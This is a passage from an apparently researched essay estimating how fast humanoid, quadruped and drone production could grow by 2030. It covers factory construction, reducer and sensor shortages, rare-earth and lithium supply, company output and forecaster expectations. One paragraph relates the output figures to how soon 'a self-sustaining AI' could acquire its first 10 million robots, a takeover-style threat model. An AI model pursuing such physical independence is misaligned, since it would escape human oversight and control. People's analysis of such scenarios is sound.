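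They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the normal range, based on what they consider the most comparable cases. That range excludes rubber and drones. Excluding rubber is easy to justify because the industry started from almost nothing, which makes rapid percentage growth easier. Even so, it took four years and enormous government funding to build. The drone figure of 32 percent growth a year is oddly low, because makers of small attack drones went from artisan workshops to producing more than 2 million a year during the war. The figure seems to cover the world market for all drones, including many outside the military surge.

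They apply the range to robots by multiplying it by current growth. Output of four-legged robots has been doubling every 10 months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2-fold to about fivefold growth a year, so output would double every five to seven months.

For humanoids, Denain and Rivière suppose that the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027, a date they chose to make the numbers concrete, not as a prediction. They assume that by then factories make about 200,000 humanoids a year and growth has slowed to one doubling every nine months. Three years of accelerated growth would raise output to roughly 10 million to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

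The upper figure requires humanoid output to grow about 5.5-fold a year for three years, faster than any industry in the table. At the growth rates of wartime tank production, output would reach between 1.4 million a year (at the Soviet rate) and 18 million (at the American rate). Robot production could grow faster than these historical cases because robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to their buyers than shells or rubber. It could also grow more slowly, because wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made.

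### Building and staffing the factories

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Binder gives 168 days for the same plant, which is consistent if those are working days. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited money, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries, it would take two years or more.

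Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles, and Denain and Rivière estimate 6 to 10 months for a complete refit in the United States. Tesla has since replaced car lines with a robot line in Fremont, California. It announced early in 2026 that it would stop making its Model S and Model X cars there. According to its second-quarter update, it began building the line for its Optimus humanoid once the old lines were gone. The first robots came off the new line by October, about nine months after the announcement.

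A factory may produce its first robot long before it reaches full output. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) reports that Tesla has installed most of a production line designed to make a million robots a year. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects it to take at least another year to reach that rate because parts of the robot are still changing.

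Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the floor space needed on RoboFab, Agility Robotics' humanoid factory, which covers about 6,500 square metres and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will produce 60 percent of that, or a little under one humanoid per square metre per year, which is close to the number of cars that car plants make per square metre. Ten million humanoids a year would therefore need about 10 million square metres. They compare that to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, but Tesla says that plant has over 900,000 square metres of floor space, so 11 would be enough.

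The estimate depends on a target that RoboFab is far from meeting. It currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year and would have to increase output 12- to 40-fold in the same space to reach even the reduced figure.

The staffing estimate is also uncertain. Denain and Rivière allow for 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the finished plants, based on battery and car factories. If the plants had as many workers per square metre as RoboFab, which is planned to have 500 employees, they would need almost 800,000, though Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to need fewer workers for their size. Even 800,000 would be about 6 percent of the 13 million US manufacturing workers, and most of the jobs require no advanced skills, so companies could train people during construction. None of these figures includes the workers who would make the parts.

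### The parts that would run out first

Some parts are so common that robots would barely affect the market. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. Precision parts for moving a robot's joints are much scarcer.

The scarcest are reducers, the gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for torque. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, depending on its design. Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, usually go into joints that bear a lot of weight, such as the hips. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Strain wave reducers are compact enough for wrists and fingers. In the humanoid that Denain and Rivière use for their estimates, the first two types set the same limit:

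3 million planetary reducers a year ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 robots

2 million cycloidal reducers a year ÷ 4 per robot = 500,000 robots

The table shows the limits for the other scarce parts and how much supply would have to grow to make 10 million humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year at today's supply | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
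| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Encoders, which measure a joint's angle | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a push or pull | 1.5 million | 7 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2 times |

These limits assume that humanoids get the world's entire supply, but other machines need the same parts. If the 570,000 robotic arms that manufacturers make each year used three cycloidal reducers each, the remaining reducers would be enough for only about 70,000 humanoids.

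Some of the limits may also be too low, because there is little public data on how many of these parts companies make. And suppliers can expand. Making reducers accurate to within micrometres is demanding, but it is far easier than making chips and doesn't require clean rooms. Chinese firms are already taking business from the established Japanese makers by accepting lower profits and investing heavily.

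Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to grow at least fourfold by 2030 even without a surge in demand, enough for about 2 million humanoids a year. With a surge, they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 million to 15 million a year. Quadrupeds would also draw on that supply, because each uses about four planetary reducers. Making 7.5 million humanoids and 11.5 million quadrupeds a year, the middle of the ranges they consider realistic, would take about 30 times today's output of planetary reducers, which is the most growth they think possible.

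### Why better hands would lower the limit

These calculations are for a fairly cheap robot with simple hands. More dexterous hands need many more small motors, and each motor may need its own reducer. Denain and Rivière write that the current Optimus has about 50 actuators per hand, and that copying its design could increase the number of reducers in a robot threefold or more.

According to Teslamagz, Tesla's own patent application describes half as many actuators, with 25 for each hand and 50 for the pair. The actuators sit in the forearm and pull on thin cables, three for each finger. The hand can move in 22 independent ways, compared with about 27 for a human hand.

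The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion. The parts table implies about 22 reducers in the basic humanoid, so 50 more would bring the total to 72, just over three times as many. Adding 50 in each hand would bring it to over five times as many. If all 50 extra reducers were strain wave reducers, each robot would need 62 of those instead of 12, and today's supply would cover about 190,000 humanoids a year instead of a million. The real limit could be even lower, because finger joints need much smaller reducers than suppliers mostly make.

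Tesla has already had trouble making hands. The Information reported in 2025 that some nearly finished Optimus robots were sitting unused because they had no hands or lower forearms. On Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, an engineer said that the hand was one of the hardest parts of the hardware and that its custom gears might not be reliable enough. Musk said that fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but still survive constant wear. Other companies want dexterous hands too. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* describes one that can pick up coins and use a screwdriver.

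Many jobs don't require such hands. Denain and Rivière expect early demand to come from warehouses and light manufacturing, where simple grippers are often enough. Physical Intelligence's robots did most of Holson's original chores with simple grippers. A shortage of small reducers would therefore affect which jobs robots could take first, as well as the number of robots.

### Where production could be by the end of 2030

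If demand surged at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. Humanoid makers would then have only about two years of rapid growth before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière combine the limits on factories and parts into the following estimates of yearly output by then.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
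| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Producing more than 15 million humanoids a year would take unusual luck, especially with gear reducers, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands. Drone production could grow sooner because companies can make drones without purpose-built factories.

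The plausible range for humanoids is lower than both the 10 million to 30 million from the wartime comparison and the current trend. If output kept doubling every six months, it would pass 16 million in 2030 without any surge in demand, so Denain and Rivière expect growth to slow even if demand for robots is very high.

To compare these rates with the number of robots an AI would need, suppose annual output grew by a constant percentage from 200,000 to between 5 million and 10 million over three years. Factories would make roughly 4.5 million to 7.5 million humanoids in that time. Another year at the final rate would bring the total to between 9.5 million and 17.5 million. The upper end of that range isn't far below the 20 million that Binder's model gives for the United States alone after four years.

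A self-sustaining AI could therefore have its first 10 million robots by 2031 or early 2032, if the surge came when Denain and Rivière imagine and the robots were good enough. Keeping 30 million in service would be harder. If each robot lasted three years, factories making 5 million a year could sustain at most 15 million at once. Even 10 million a year would be small compared with the billion or so people who do manual work.

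### Why an estimate based on cars is so much higher

Todd's estimate of about a billion robots a year, based on the weight of the world's cars, is at least 100 times the rate Denain and Rivière find plausible. The estimates differ partly because Todd allows up to five years for companies to convert every car factory, while Denain and Rivière allow three years in total and don't assume that people stop buying cars.

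The rest of the difference comes from comparing cars and humanoids by weight in one estimate and by factory floor space in the other. One car weighs as much as about 19 humanoids, which Todd reduces to nine to allow for lost capacity. Based on the RoboFab figure, the same floor space would produce slightly fewer humanoids than cars. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would produce about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure.

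Tesla's plans support Todd's ratio better than Agility's do. Tesla used to list the capacity of its Model S and Model X lines at 100,000 cars a year, and it hopes to make a million robots a year in the same space, or ten for each car. Neither company has come near its target, so nobody yet knows which ratio is more accurate.

Reducers are a bigger problem for Todd's estimate, because cars don't contain the precision types that robots use. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output. Denain and Rivière think a 30-fold increase in three years is about the most suppliers could manage.

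### Magnets, lithium and dependence on China

Epoch's parts list covers finished components in more detail than the materials in them. Compact electric motors usually use strong rare-earth magnets, and China makes about 90% of them. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and magnets containing them. Musk told investors that month that the rules were delaying Optimus because China wanted assurances that the magnets wouldn't be used for military purposes.

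The amount of magnet material needed would be manageable at first. If each humanoid used 3 kilograms, building 10 million a year would take 30,000 tonnes, very roughly a tenth of what the world makes now. Building a billion a year would take about ten times current production. For the next few years, the greater risk is that one government could withhold supplies from factories abroad. Engineers can build motors without rare earths, but those motors are usually heavier for the same force, which is a drawback in an arm that has to lift its own motors.

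Lithium would limit production only at much larger numbers. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. If each humanoid carried 2 kilowatt-hours, 10 million robots would use 1 percent of that and a billion would use all of it. At about 100 grams of lithium per kilowatt-hour, making a billion robots a year would need about 200,000 tonnes. The US Geological Survey estimates that the world's mines produced about 240,000 tonnes in 2024. Lithium mining would have to nearly double, unless people bought fewer electric cars or robot makers used batteries without lithium.

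China also has most of the humanoid makers, and many of their suppliers are in the same industrial areas, so companies can quickly test and change new parts. Epoch's fastest construction times are also for China. If Western countries refused to buy Chinese robots and parts, or China refused to sell them, world production could still grow quickly, but most of the new robots would be in China. Western makers would have to wait for their own factories, and then for their own suppliers of reducers and magnets.

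### What companies have made and what they plan

Chinese makers have produced far more humanoids than American ones, while Tesla has announced by far the largest targets. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) reports that the company had built around 18,000 two-legged humanoids by 12 August 2026. According to its prospectus, Unitree built 5,716 in 2025, so it must have built more than 12,000 before 2025 and in the first seven and a half months of 2026 combined. Market-research firms counted only 5,000 to just over 7,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. Unitree may have a growing stock of unsold robots, or the firms may have missed some sales.

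AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times. Its first-half revenue was close to 2 billion yuan, about $300 million. Even if all of that came from the 9,700 humanoids it says it shipped, the average price would be only about $31,000.

The number of small consumer robots can grow even faster. *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Chinese company finished its 5,000th personal robot on 25 October and its 10,000th two weeks later. At that pace, it would produce 130,000 a year. However, two weeks of production don't show that the company can sustain that pace or sell that many robots, and a robot for homes, shops and schools may not need joints strong enough for factory work.

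Tesla plans to make many more robots, but has missed its targets. In January 2025 it aimed to build several thousand Optimus robots that year, according to Fortune (2025). Musk later set the goal at 5,000, but when The Information reported on the missing hands, Tesla seemed likely to fall well short. The company now plans to make a million a year at Fremont and eventually 10 million a year at a second factory in Texas. On its July earnings call, Tesla said it would make more of the parts itself in Texas and described mass production as extremely difficult (Statementdog, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

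Tesla hasn't published how many robots it makes. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) notes that the October results left the space for Optimus capacity blank and gave no figures for orders or sales. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk says the slowest to arrive will determine output. He expects deliveries to other companies to begin around the end of 2027. Before then, he wants Optimus to wear out less quickly and its AI to improve.

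Tesla also plans to use its first large batch, 10,000 to 20,000 robots, for training. The robots would practise tasks, because Tesla has no fleet already at work that could collect data. They would not replace any workers, although the batch would be about as large as the world's entire production of humanoids in 2025.

Other Western makers have smaller plans. Figure said in 2025 that its first production line could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, but by IDC's count it shipped only tens that year. Agile Robots, based in Munich, plans to make 1,000 to 2,000 compact humanoids with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2027, mainly for researchers, according to TechNode's *Agile Robots plans up to 2,000 research humanoids through Nvidia partnership* (2026).

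Humanoid output is ahead of the path in Epoch's scenario. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments from July to September, a rate of at least 64,000 a year. To reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, output would have to double about every ten months, and it has recently been doubling in around six. That progress depends on demand, much of which still comes from shows, research and data collection. It doesn't require Tesla to meet its targets.

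### What forecasters expect

As of October 2025, the combined user forecast on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was that companies would sell 3.47 million humanoids for household tasks before 2031. That is surprisingly high, because it exceeds the number of humanoids of all kinds that factories would make at the top of Epoch's "clearly achievable" range. They would make about 3 million in three years if output grew steadily from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 3 million a year at the end of 2030. But only 23 people had made predictions, and household robots need to cope with more varied surroundings than factory robots do.

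Forecasters have become more optimistic that a general-purpose robot that costs under $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video will be on sale before 2030. The probability on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* rose from 45 percent in October 2025 to 74 percent in July 2026, with 112 forecasters by then. Some humanoids already cost less than $20,000, so the harder condition is learning new tasks from video.

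A third question, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, had a median answer of August 2030 from 19 forecasters in June 2026. In Epoch's scenario, demand for robots that can do most manual jobs surges at the end of 2027, and by August 2030 companies have spent more than two years expanding their factories to meet it. If the forecasters are right, that surge is probably too early, since assembling a computer is easier than much of the work those robots would have to do.
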